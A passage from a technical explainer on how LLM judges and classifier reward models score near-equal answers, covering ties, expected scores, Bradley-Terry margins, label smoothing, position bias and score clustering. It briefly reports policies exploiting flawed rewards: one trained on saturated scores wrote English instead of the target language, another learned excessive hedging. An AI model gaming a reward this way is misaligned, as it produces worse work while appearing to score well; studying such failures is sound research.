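So the same models can write more varied scores when they have other translations to compare. This is the best evidence here that grading each translation by itself contributes to the pile-up, though the test didn't fully isolate that cause. The group prompt changed the instructions as well as showing the model several translations at once. In the test sets with human ratings, each group also had to include the translations that people had rated highest and lowest, so there was usually a difference in quality to find. Even with the group prompt, Gemini gave the maximum score to at least a fifth of the translations in every set, though some of them may have deserved it.

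The more varied scores were also more accurate. Averaged over six test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly when it graded each answer alone and 70.1% when it graded them as a group. The largest gain, from 51.3% to 88.9%, came on a set full of idioms, slang and specialist terms, where the judge had to prefer an expert's translation to one from a much weaker model. As with Long-form RewardBench, ties lower these figures, because a tie counts as wrong unless the reference ratings also tie. But on the idiom set, breaking ties at random could have raised the 51.3% to about 76% at most, so ties can't explain the whole gain.

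Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A judge may not detect a small difference in style without another translation for comparison. It may also give a high score to a fluent mistranslation that would look wrong next to a correct version. They illustrate both reasons with examples but don't test them separately. If the second is right, a row of maximum scores on hard material may include serious errors as well as good answers. Girrbach and colleagues similarly suggest that scores are high in general because most responses seem strong in isolation, but they don't test this either.

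Scoring each response separately can't be enough to cause ties, because ordinary classifiers do it too and almost never tie. Yang and colleagues trained three reward models from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. A generative model that scored translations one at a time ordered 48.6% of pairs correctly, a Bradley-Terry classifier 62.1%, and GRRM, their generative model that scores a group together, 64.4%. The classifier's lead over the first model suggests that the written grade and the training behind it also matter. It doesn't show how much each matters, because the two models learned from different kinds of labels and the rule for ties favours models that rarely tie.

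There is less evidence about newer judges. In a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna judged translations from two systems side by side, with a human translation and an expert's comments, and declared a tie in only 4.3% of cases. This fits the pattern of few ties in direct comparisons, but it doesn't show how often the same model would give those translations equal scores if it scored each one alone.

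Saturated scores then caused trouble in training because Yang and colleagues used GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of translations that all receive the maximum score. Rewards from the generative model that graded each translation alone climbed quickly and levelled off near the maximum early in training, while rewards from GRRM rose more slowly and kept varying.

The translations were poor despite the early plateau. The policy trained on the lone grader's scores often wrote English when the task called for another language, and the reward model did not penalise it. On translation from English into seven other languages, a separate judge gave the policy 65.7 out of 100 before this training and 8.2 after it. Training with GRRM instead raised the score to 83.9. Training with the Bradley-Terry classifier, which readily produced different scores, left it at 64.9.

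## What token probabilities preserve and what they flatten

When two good answers get the same written score from different token probabilities, their expected scores can still differ. Suppose a judge grades answers A and B to the basil question separately, with these results.

| Answer | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Probability of 10 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
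| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 9 | 9.2 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 9 | 9.0 |

The expected score for A is 8 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = 9.2, and for B it is 9.0, so best-of-N would return A instead of picking at random. This is an improvement only if small differences like this one usually favour the better answer.

The program has to rescale the score probabilities so that they sum to one, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores. If 5% of A's probability went to such tokens and the program skipped this step, A would get 0.95 × 9.2 = 8.74 and score below B.

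### How much the expected score recovers

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of getting a score from a judge's probabilities. The mode is the most probable score, which greedy decoding outputs, and the mean is the average score weighted by probability. They tested four judge models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, on answer pairs from the original RewardBench and from MT-Bench. They counted a tie as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

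The figures below are for RewardBench, where the judges graded each answer alone from 1 to 9 without reasoning first.

| Judge | Accuracy of the mode | Accuracy of the mean | Pairs tied by the mode | Accuracy of the mean on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the tied pairs. Random tie-breaking would get 50% of them right, so the mean should add 17% × 22 = 3.7 points for GPT-4o, and it added 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. The mean and the mode were about equally accurate on pairs that the mode did not tie.

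Using a finer scale did not improve accuracy the way averaging did. When the judges graded from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's mode tied 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy stayed at about 72%. This is probably because the most probable token on a long scale is still one of a few numbers that the judge gives often, like those Kim and colleagues found when they changed the limits of the scale.

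Wang and colleagues also rounded each expected score to the nearest whole number. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o's rounded means tied only 3% of pairs and were 86.5% accurate, compared with 86.7% without rounding. So whole numbers aren't the main problem, and a developer can use them with little loss if the program averages before it rounds.

These results are good evidence that the probabilities contain information the written grade leaves out, but weaker evidence about near-equal answers. Most RewardBench pairs have a clear winner, and the MT-Bench accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. That requirement would usually have excluded a pair like A and B, which splits people 55 to 45.

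The study also calculated the squared error between each method's prediction and the share of raters who preferred an answer for all 1,814 comparisons, including the contested pairs. Using the mean instead of the mode cut this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. Part of this reduction is unavoidable, because the mode can only predict a win, a tie or a loss, and none of these is close to a share such as 70%. The reduction doesn't establish that the mean ordered the contested pairs correctly.

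Taking the expected score also discards the spread of the distribution. An answer certain to get a 9 and one equally likely to get an 8 or a 10 both average 9.0. Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse score, which subtracts a penalty for spread below the average and would give these two answers 9.0 and 8.3. It raised accuracy on the 9-point scale only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

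### What TrustJudge proves

*TrustJudge* proves that different score probabilities can produce the same written score, and that the expected scores differ in at least some of those cases. The probabilities for A and B above are an example if the written score is the most probable one.

The theorem proves very little about grading, because it would hold equally well if B were the better answer, and the expected scores would then put the pair in the wrong order. It also doesn't show that expected scores separate every pair of answers whose token probabilities differ. The evidence for using expected scores has to come from experiments.

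*TrustJudge* mostly measures consistency. One of its measures, the conflict ratio, is the share of pairs in which a judge's separate scores disagree with its direct comparison. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the ratio was 23.3% for written scores on a five-point scale, 17.1% for expected scores on that scale, and 14.9% for expected scores on a 100-point scale. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge picks a winner in the direct comparison, so any method that breaks ties has an advantage, though breaking them at random would remove only about half of those conflicts.

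Expected scores made the judges noticeably more consistent with themselves but only slightly more accurate, at least as measured by agreement with human-verified scores. The expected score was closer than the written score to the human-verified one in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale, where 50% would be an even split.

The details of the calculation can also flatten scores. The printed formula in *TrustJudge* puts the score probabilities through a softmax, the function that normally turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities. Applying it a second time pulls the probabilities closer together. On a ten-point scale, it would change the expected scores of A and B from 9.2 and 9.0 to about 5.92 and 5.89. This keeps their order but shrinks the gap to about an eighth of its size. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities back to raw outputs first,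 which would avoid the problem, so the formula may just be loosely written and is worth checking before use.

### Verdict probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form

Pairwise judges have no written grade to round. A judge that answers with "A" or "B" computes a raw output, called a logit, for each token. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Over the two verdict tokens, this gives

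P("A") = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B))

where z(A) and z(B) are the logits. Dividing the top and bottom by e^z(A) turns it into

P("A") = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(A) − z(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry rule, with a difference in logits in place of a classifier's difference in scores. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) present the two formulas side by side in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. In practice the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities of "A" and "B" sum to slightly less than 100%. But the softmax denominator cancels in the ratio P("A") / P("B"), so the logarithm of the ratio is still exactly z(A) − z(B).

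The training losses also match. The usual loss for the generative model is the negative log probability of the correct verdict token, which becomes the Bradley-Terry loss under the formula above. If 55% of the labels favour A over B, both kinds of model minimise their loss at a margin of 0.20. If 95% favour A over D, the margin is about 3 for both. The formula does not require a generative model to have smaller margins between good answers than a classifier would.

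Generative and classifier reward models can behave differently even when they use the same formula, because only the generative model's logits depend on both answers and on their order. They can also learn different things from the same data, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared the accuracy of the two designs for GRAM.

In either model, the margin between two answers measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, which can differ from how much better it is. If two answers were identical except that one had a typo, nearly everyone would prefer the other, so an ideal model of either kind would give the pair a wide margin even though the difference in quality is tiny.

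### Label smoothing shrinks large margins most

Developers sometimes train generative reward models with label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the correct token with something lower. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues use a smoothing factor ε of 0.1, so the target is 90% for the correct verdict and 10% for the wrong one. They show that the smoothed loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. When A is the labelled winner,

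loss = −log σ(z(A) − z(B)) + ε × (z(A) − z(B))

where σ is the logistic function.

It's natural to suspect that this penalty is what makes generative graders score good answers alike. To check, suppose that a share p of people prefer A, and that the training labels reflect this. Smoothing moves 10% of the target from A to B when A wins and 10% from B to A when B wins, so the average target for A becomes

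q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.1, q = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the ideal margin is the log-odds of q, ln(q / (1 − q)).

| Pair | Margin without smoothing | Share preferring A | Smoothed target | Margin with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| A and D | 3.00 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |

A's lead over D shrinks by 39%, but A's lead over B shrinks by only 20%. The gap between the two good answers therefore grows from 6.7% to 8.7% of the gap between good and bad answers. The order of the answers doesn't change, because q always rises with p. So label smoothing alone can't explain why a grader would lose distinctions among good answers in particular.

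These numbers depend on how the code defines ε. Some implementations spread the 10% over all the labels, including the correct one, which leaves 5% on the wrong verdict. The margins would then be 0.18 and 2.28, but the pattern would be the same. A developer could also add the penalty to a classifier's loss, so smoothing is a training choice rather than an inherent difference between the designs.

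Smoothing matters more for pairs where every label favours the same answer. Without it, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 makes the best margin ln 9, or about 2.2. That limit helps when each training pair has only one label, because a model that memorised its training data would otherwise keep widening the margin even on pairs that people find nearly equal.

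Wang and colleagues report small gains in accuracy from smoothing alone. An 8-billion-parameter generative model went from 80.0% to 80.7% on RewardBench, and a 3-billion-parameter one from 78.8% to 79.0%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, so these results don't show what happened to the margins.

### Weak references and position bias

Other steps, such as using a probability as the reward, can flatten the differences among good answers even when the logits are right. GRAM scores each candidate by its probability of beating a reference answer, so the score depends on how good the reference is. The table shows the ideal probabilities for the basil answers, first with C, a good answer, as the reference, and then with D, the bad one.

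| Answer | True utility | Probability of beating C | Probability of beating D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| B | 1.8 | 52.5% | 94.3% |
| C | 1.7 | 50.0% | 93.7% |
| D | −1.0 | 6.3% | 50.0% |

With C as the reference, A leads B by 4.9 percentage points. With D, the lead is only 1.0 point, because all three good answers beat D nearly every time. The logistic curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

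Xu and colleagues use the same kind of reward and see this flattening as an advantage. Once a policy's answer clearly beats the reference answer, improving it further adds little reward, so the policy has less incentive to exploit flaws in the reward model. When the two answers are close, small differences in quality still affect the reward. This works well if the reference improves along with the policy. But if the policy starts beating the reference almost every time, its good answers all get rewards near 1.

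Converting a classifier's score difference to a probability also flattens it, through the same curve. In both cases, taking the log-odds, as Mahan and colleagues do, restores the original margin, so A leads B by 0.2 whichever reference is used. Best-of-N doesn't need this step because the probabilities rank the answers in the same order.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders can leave a position bias that shrinks small margins proportionally more than large ones, the opposite of what label smoothing does. Suppose a judge's logits contain the true margin plus 2 in favour of whichever answer comes first. For A and B, whose true margin is 0.20, the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 14% chance when A comes second. The average is 52.1%, which implies a margin of 0.08, a loss of 58%. For A and D, the same calculation reduces the margin from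 3.0 to about 1.8, a loss of 39%. If the bias is the same in both orders, averaging the logit differences instead of the probabilities removes it.

Even the average probability is far better than keeping only the two verdicts, which here would cancel out into a tie. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote a brief explanation and then chose one of the answers or a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking the most probable verdict. Ties counted as half right, so random tie-breaking would not have produced this gain. Even where the judge's verdict flipped with the order, its probabilities often still favoured the better answer.

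*TrustJudge* reports smaller gains from a similar method. Adding up the probabilities from both answer orders raised the share of correct pairwise results from 72.1% to 78.9% with Llama-3.2-3B as the judge, and from 80.4% to 81.6% with Llama-3.1-70B. Ties counted as wrong whenever one answer was better, which favours a method that produces fewer ties.

### After reasoning, the verdict is almost certain

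In the worked examples so far, the judge gives its verdict immediately, but many generative reward models write out their reasoning first. Once a judge has written that A is clearer, more practical and therefore the better answer, the next token is almost certain to be "A". The probability of that token mostly reflects how closely the verdict follows from the preceding text, so it is a poor measure of how much better A is.

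To get the judge's overall preference, you have to average over the different reasoning it might have written:

P("A") = Σ P(reasoning) × P("A" given that reasoning)

Suppose 55% of the judge's possible lines of reasoning favour A over B, and each leads to its verdict with a probability of 99%. The overall probability of "A" is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 54.9%, which is almost exactly right. But a developer who runs the judge once sees a probability of either 99% or 1%. Either result implies a margin of 4.6, in favour of A or B, which is 23 times the true margin. A comparison of A with D would also give 99% in most runs, so the two margins look the same even though the margin between A and D should be 15 times the margin between A and B.

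Here the grader gives near-equal answers very different scores rather than similar ones, and which answer scores higher varies from run to run. Taking the log-odds doesn't help here, although it did with a weak reference. The log-odds of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by 2.3, more than ten times the true margin between A and B, and that difference may come only from how firmly the last sentence of the reasoning was worded.

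Repeated sampling can recover the preference, but it takes many samples when the answers are close. Mahan and colleagues note that a preference probability can come from vote counts as well as from token probabilities, and in their experiments they took a majority vote over 32 samples. If the judge has a 55% chance of picking A in each sample, A's share of 32 votes has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 55% from 50%. The majority would pick A only about seven times in ten. For an obvious pair like A and D, a handful of samples is enough.

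Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows a judge's verdict distribution. For each pair, they coded one answer as 0 and the other as 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the judge's verdict distribution, then averaged the results over all pairs. For a single pair, the standard deviation is close to 0.5 for a 55% preference, about 0.22 for a 95% preference and 0 for complete certainty.

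| Judge | Test set | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 0.331 | 0.186 |

GPT-4o's verdicts became almost completely certain after reasoning. An average of 0.002 could result from one coin toss in every 250 pairs, with certain verdicts on the rest. Llama's verdicts narrowed much less, so reasoning does not always push the probability to 0 or 1. GPT-4o's probabilities were also fairly extreme before reasoning. That may be reasonable on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner, but it would be a mistake on pairs like A and B.

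Reasoning also narrowed the judges' probability distributions when they scored each answer alone. On the 9-point scale, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The mean score then stays closer to the written score and adds less information. For Llama, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy by 7.1 points without reasoning and 3.1 points with it.

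Reasoning can still help a judge. When the four judges gave scores and the mean was used, they were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But when they just named the better answer, the smaller judges usually did better with reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, got 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The prompts asked for only a brief explanation, and the study did not average over several samples of reasoning. Newer judges that reason at length could behave differently, both when giving scores and when naming the better answer.

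In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues argue that this collapse makes verdict probabilities poorly calibrated as rewards, and they build rewards from rankings instead. Their training results suggest that the collapse is only part of the problem. They trained policies with verdict probabilities from graders that reasoned first and graders that didn't. Removing the reasoning improved 14 of 20 benchmark results and worsened five, with an average gain of about half a point. A grader that skips reasoning may have better-calibrated probabilities but pick the wrong answer more often, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

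## What training on pairs teaches a classifier

How a classifier reward model scores near-equal answers depends mainly on what it learned from labelled pairs. It doesn't write a grade that has to be rounded, or produce reasoning that makes its verdict more certain.

### The margin that training aims for

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that names the winner. Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss,

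loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ is the logistic function. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gave to the labelled result. The gradient of this loss determines how hard one label pushes the two scores apart:

push = 1 − σ(margin)

The push towards a wider margin equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite result. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and just under 0.05 at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers the loss on a single label.

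Conflicting labels stop the widening. Suppose many people compare A with B and a share p of them prefer A. Their labels push the margin up and everyone else's push it down, so the average push is

p × (1 − σ(margin)) − (1 − p) × σ(margin) = p − σ(margin)

The scores stop changing when σ(margin) = p, so the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. That is 0.2 for A over B and about 3.0 for A over D. If the model scored A 1.0 above B, it would be predicting a 73% preference for A, and further training would narrow the gap toward 0.2.

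So a perfectly trained classifier also scores near-equal answers close together. Training also does little to make it rank them correctly. Giving A and B the same score would raise the average loss on that pair by only 0.005, while giving A and D the same score would raise it by 0.50. Even scoring B 0.2 above A would raise the average loss on their pair by only 0.02.

Classifiers still seem to have two advantages. Their output is continuous, so they almost never tie, and they learn directly from relative judgements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that people's scores also hide differences, and that comparing responses directly reveals some of them. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference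 in 45.5% of cases.

But a reward model doesn't need pairs to learn such differences. Wang and colleagues also trained regression models, which output a single number in the same way but learn to predict each response's rating separately. They started all the models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and compared them on RewardBench, including its Chat-Hard category, which they describe as comparing good responses with great ones.

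| Training | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Bradley-Terry classifier | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Generative model that names the better response | 90.0% | 80.0% |

The classifier and the generative model learned from the same preferences and scored about equally well on Chat-Hard, while the model trained without comparisons scored highest. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they don't suggest that training on pairs makes a model especially good at separating good answers from great ones.

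### What one noisy label does

The ideal margin of 0.2 assumes that many people compare A with B. In practice, a preference dataset usually contains each pair once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts typical reward-modelling datasets, where each response appears in just one comparison, with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by people's votes. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model.

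Classifiers can learn from such sparse data because they score a response from its hidden state, so training on one pair also affects the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, the learned scores converge to the true ones, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. With limited data, the scores are least reliable for comparing responses of nearly equal quality.

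If answer A beats answer B 55% of the time, a single label shows only which one won, not how close the contest was. To learn the corresponding margin of 0.2, the model needs many pairs that have the same kind of difference, such as slightly clearer advice, but conflicting labels. Clearly distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes nearly 400 such pairs. With fewer, the model may instead fit length, tone or chance patterns in the sample.

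Slight preferences can also be partly artificial. When Wang and colleagues' annotators called one response slightly better, they chose the second response about 56% of the time. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. If reading order was the cause, the bias was about as strong as people's real preference for A over B. A classifier isn't given the order, so this bias would be pure label noise in its training data.

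Sun and colleagues tested the effect of similar pairs in a simulation. For each prompt, they generated ten responses and built the training pair either from the two in the middle of the ranking or from the best and the worst. An existing reward model labeled the pairs, with more mistakes when the two responses were close in quality. The researchers trained small reward models on these labels and judged each by how much best-of-500 selection raised the score from the model that had labeled the pairs.

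Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while training on the best and worst responses worked well. This shows that a classifier can learn very little from near-equal pairs when each has one noisy label. Ordinary preference datasets may have the same problem, because randomly chosen pairs had about as small an average quality gap as the middle pairs did. The labels were simulated, and the test covered the whole range of quality, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models ordered good answers in particular.

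Comparing answers to different prompts fixed much of this, because such answers usually differ more in quality. The result is surprising, since best-of-N only needs the order of answers to the same prompt, and it weakens the idea that classifiers gain an advantage from training on same-prompt pairs. Comparing an answer about basil with one about tax may be much harder for people than for a reward model, so the fix may not work with human labels.

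One reason not to train only on lopsided pairs is that the logistic curve is nearly flat at the extremes, so small errors in a predicted preference there become large errors in the margin. An error of one percentage point shifts the margin between A and B by 0.04, but the margin between A and D by 0.22. Sun and colleagues conclude from their theory that the compared answers should be fairly close in reward. Close pairs are therefore better for measuring the size of a margin, but only with enough labels to average out the noise.

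The same study compared Bradley-Terry models with what it calls "classification" models. Its Bradley-Terry models are trained on pairs and correspond to what is usually called a classifier reward model. Its "classification" models ignore the pairing. Each learns to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won (labeled 1) or lost (labeled 0), and its raw output is the score.

In tests with 40,000 comparisons and label error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley-Terry models did better than the "classification" models when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As errors increased, the "classification" models lost less accuracy and overtook them. Nearly equal pairs have far more than 10% wrong labels. If the better answer is preferred only 55% of the time, 45% of the labels are wrong. The comparison doesn't cover generative graders, but it suggests that the standard loss on pairs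 is fairly sensitive to the kind of label noise found in close pairs.

### Preference strength and tie labels

A common response to this noise is to discard the close pairs. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two responses equally good, because they wanted them to look for small differences. They then averaged the three most similar judgements on each pair and left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers collected four levels of preference and discarded the two weakest. Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but the classifier is then trained on few examples of answers that people find nearly equal.

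Another option is to train the model on how strong each preference was. Wang and colleagues recorded this strength, m, as 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, and tried two ways of adding it to the loss.

| Version | Loss, where Δ is r(winner) − r(loser) | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(Δ) | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 91.5% | 78.5% |
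| Scaled | −m × log σ(Δ) | 92.7% | 83.5% |

The margin version requires a bigger lead for stronger preferences. But it exaggerates small differences, because it requires an extra lead of 1 when the winner is only slightly better, which is five times the true margin between A and B.

Scaled Bradley-Terry gives strong preferences more weight, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. If every label on a pair has the same strength, the ideal margin is still the log-odds. The scaled version did best even on Chat-Hard, although it gives slight preferences the least weight. This result fits the evidence that labels on close pairs are mostly noise. Starting from the regression model instead of the base model raised the scaled version's Chat-Hard score further, to 85.7%.

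Tie labels take the opposite approach and use the close pairs. Liu and colleagues replace the winner with a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first answer:

loss = −z × log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) × log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. The label z is 1 for a clear win, 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The ideal Δ is about 1.1 for "slightly better" and exactly 0 for a tie, so a tie label pulls the two scores together.

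The method assumes that annotators' labels average to the true preference. For A and B, that could mean that nine in ten annotators call a tie and one prefers A, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. These labels vary much less than forced choices, so about 36 of them would distinguish a 55% preference from an even split as clearly as nearly 400 forced choices. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this benefit and report that using finer labels and replacing some of the clear pairs with ties each improved accuracy in their experiments.

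But if all ten annotators called A and B a tie, the labels would average 0.5 and the classifier would learn to score the two answers the same. Tie labels can therefore cause the same collapse in a classifier that people complain about in generative graders. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This gives the label a definite value, but it requires annotators to estimate public opinion, which they may not do well.

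### Different scores for equally good answers

Classifiers also make the opposite mistake of giving very different scores to equally good answers. Skywork V1 scored two winners of the same Wimbledon doubles title −1.7 and −8.2. That gap of 6.5 corresponds to a prediction that more than 99.8% of people would prefer one name to the other. An ideal classifier would have given the two names nearly equal scores.

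The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for this with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues base 60% of the final score on accuracy, meaning that every right answer beats every wrong one, and 40% on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Suppose a grader gives "red" 6, "green" 5, "violet" 4 and the wrong answer "brown" 1. The gap between "violet" and "brown" is 3 and the spread from "red" to "violet" is 2, so the grader passes both tests. If "violet" got 2, the gap would be 1 and the spread 4, and the grader would pass only on accuracy.

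Malik and colleagues publish results for 21 leading models and mark which ones are LLM judges.

| Type | Models | Average Ties score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 6 | 82.3 | 67.2–90.6 |
| Other reward models, mostly classifiers | 15 | 78.9 | 67.4–88.9 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the type of model is a poor predictor of its score. Training data can matter much more. The researchers' own classifiers based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 56.0 with one preference dataset, 62.4 with another and 87.6 with both. Size also helps. With both datasets, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 76.4 with 8 billion parameters and 88.3 with 70 billion.

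A coarse written scale helps on this test. A judge that gives every correct colour 10 and every wrong one 1 gets full marks, although the same coarse scoring produces ties on ordinary questions. Scores on Ties correlated less well with best-of-16 results than scores on most other parts of the benchmark, perhaps because none of the tasks in that comparison had many equally correct answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues measured oversensitivity more directly on the same questions. They rescaled each model's scores for each prompt and counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread. The four reward models they tested scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one by more than this margin in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equal scores to only 35% to 45% of the pairs that should have tied. The test may be a little harsh, because it treats all wrong answers as equally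 bad, though "brown" is arguably a better guess at a rainbow colour than "Tuesday".

A simple model explains how both figures can be true at once. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and a classifier's score equals the quality plus a random error of up to half a step either way. Every better answer still scores higher than every worse one, so the classifier looks perfect on an ordinary benchmark. Yet the scores of two equally good answers differ by a third of a step on average. Counting small gaps as ties helps only partly, because a tolerance wide enough to hide the errors also hides some real differences. Under these assumptions, Viswanathan and colleagues show that no tolerance can raise the average of discriminative ability and specificity above 83%. A cut-off midway between two levels of quality raises both measures to 100%.

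### Grouping scores into levels

Real scores have no known cut-offs, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by clustering. They run the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its internal values each time, to see how much the score varies. From this they calculate the probability that two responses' underlying scores lie within a chosen distance of each other. They put responses in the same cluster only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the cluster. Each cluster then gets a whole-number reward based on its rank.

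The researchers chose the distance separately for each family of reward models, using only 13 handwritten prompts. For the Skywork models they chose 10 points, and under the Bradley-Terry rule a 10-point lead means odds of about 22,000 to 1. The loss trains the scores to be the log-odds of human preference, but these models' scores evidently can't be read that way.

The effects on the Ties subset were mixed. Each cell below gives the result before and after clustering.

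| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | RewardBench 2 accuracy on Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Specificity improved for all four models, as did the average of specificity and discriminative ability. But accuracy on the benchmark's own measure fell sharply. That measure counts a prompt as failed if even one wrong answer shares a cluster with a correct one, so it penalizes clustering heavily. Even so, GRM's discriminative ability fell by 14 points, which is a lot for a grader whose main job is to reject bad answers.

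The stronger case for clustering comes from training, where GRPO can amplify small differences between scores. Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately added a preference for hedging to the data used to train a Bradley-Terry model. Most of the preference pairs set a correct response against an incorrect one, but 20% contained two equally correct or equally incorrect responses and favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". The model learned to prefer both correctness and hedging. A policy trained on its raw scores hedged increasingly often and got worse at the task, while clustering the scores limited the hedging and preserved most of the task performance. The experiment shows that labels on equally good answers can teach a classifier a stylistic preference, which a policy then exploits.

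They also trained policies with the four real reward models and tested them on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They report no significant losses, but results varied so much between runs that even a large drop didn't count as significant. With Skywork V2 and the stronger of two penalties on drift, the average on the MATH problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed badly.

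Clustering improved MATH scores most with ArmoRM, the weakest of the four reward models on the Ties subset. Under the stronger penalty, the policy trained with ArmoRM scored 45.1% with clustering and 20.8% without it. The policy had scored 47.2% before any training, so here clustering mostly limited the damage done by a poor reward. Clustering also slowed training by about 15%, and all the experiments used the same starting model.

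A program can mark answers to most of these tasks right or wrong, which suits a method that assumes quality falls into distinct levels. The basil answers don't fit that assumption, because A, B and C differ only slightly. Any distance wide enough to hide the classifier's errors would probably put all three in one cluster. The clustered classifier would then tie all three, as a judge does when it gives each a 9.

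### Whether fewer ties mean better discrimination

Classifiers almost never tie, but generative reward models rarely do either when scored by expected score or verdict probability. The lack of ties therefore distinguishes classifiers from written grades but not from generative reward models as a group, so it doesn't support the argument, which people sometimes make, that classifiers must discriminate better.

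The argument also depends on differences in score reflecting differences in quality, but oversensitive classifiers give different scores to equally good answers. These arbitrary differences can still be harmless in best-of-N, where it doesn't matter which of two equally good answers wins.

To be useful for selection, a classifier has to order close answers correctly more than half the time. Wang and colleagues' classifiers scored between 78% and 86% on Chat-Hard, but those pairs have a clear winner. When people split 55 to 45 on a pair, the loss favors the right order only weakly, nearly half the labels are wrong, and many developers leave such pairs out. A classifier may well have some skill on these pairs, but its lack of ties isn't evidence that it does.

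### Scores with no fixed zero

A developer can't tell from a classifier's scores whether the best answer is good enough, even if the classifier orders the answers perfectly. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers, usually to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could be shifted by a different arbitrary constant. A score of 2.0 for basil answer A therefore doesn't mean that A is good. If all four answers recommended a dark cupboard, best-of-four would return the best-written one, and its score might look normal.

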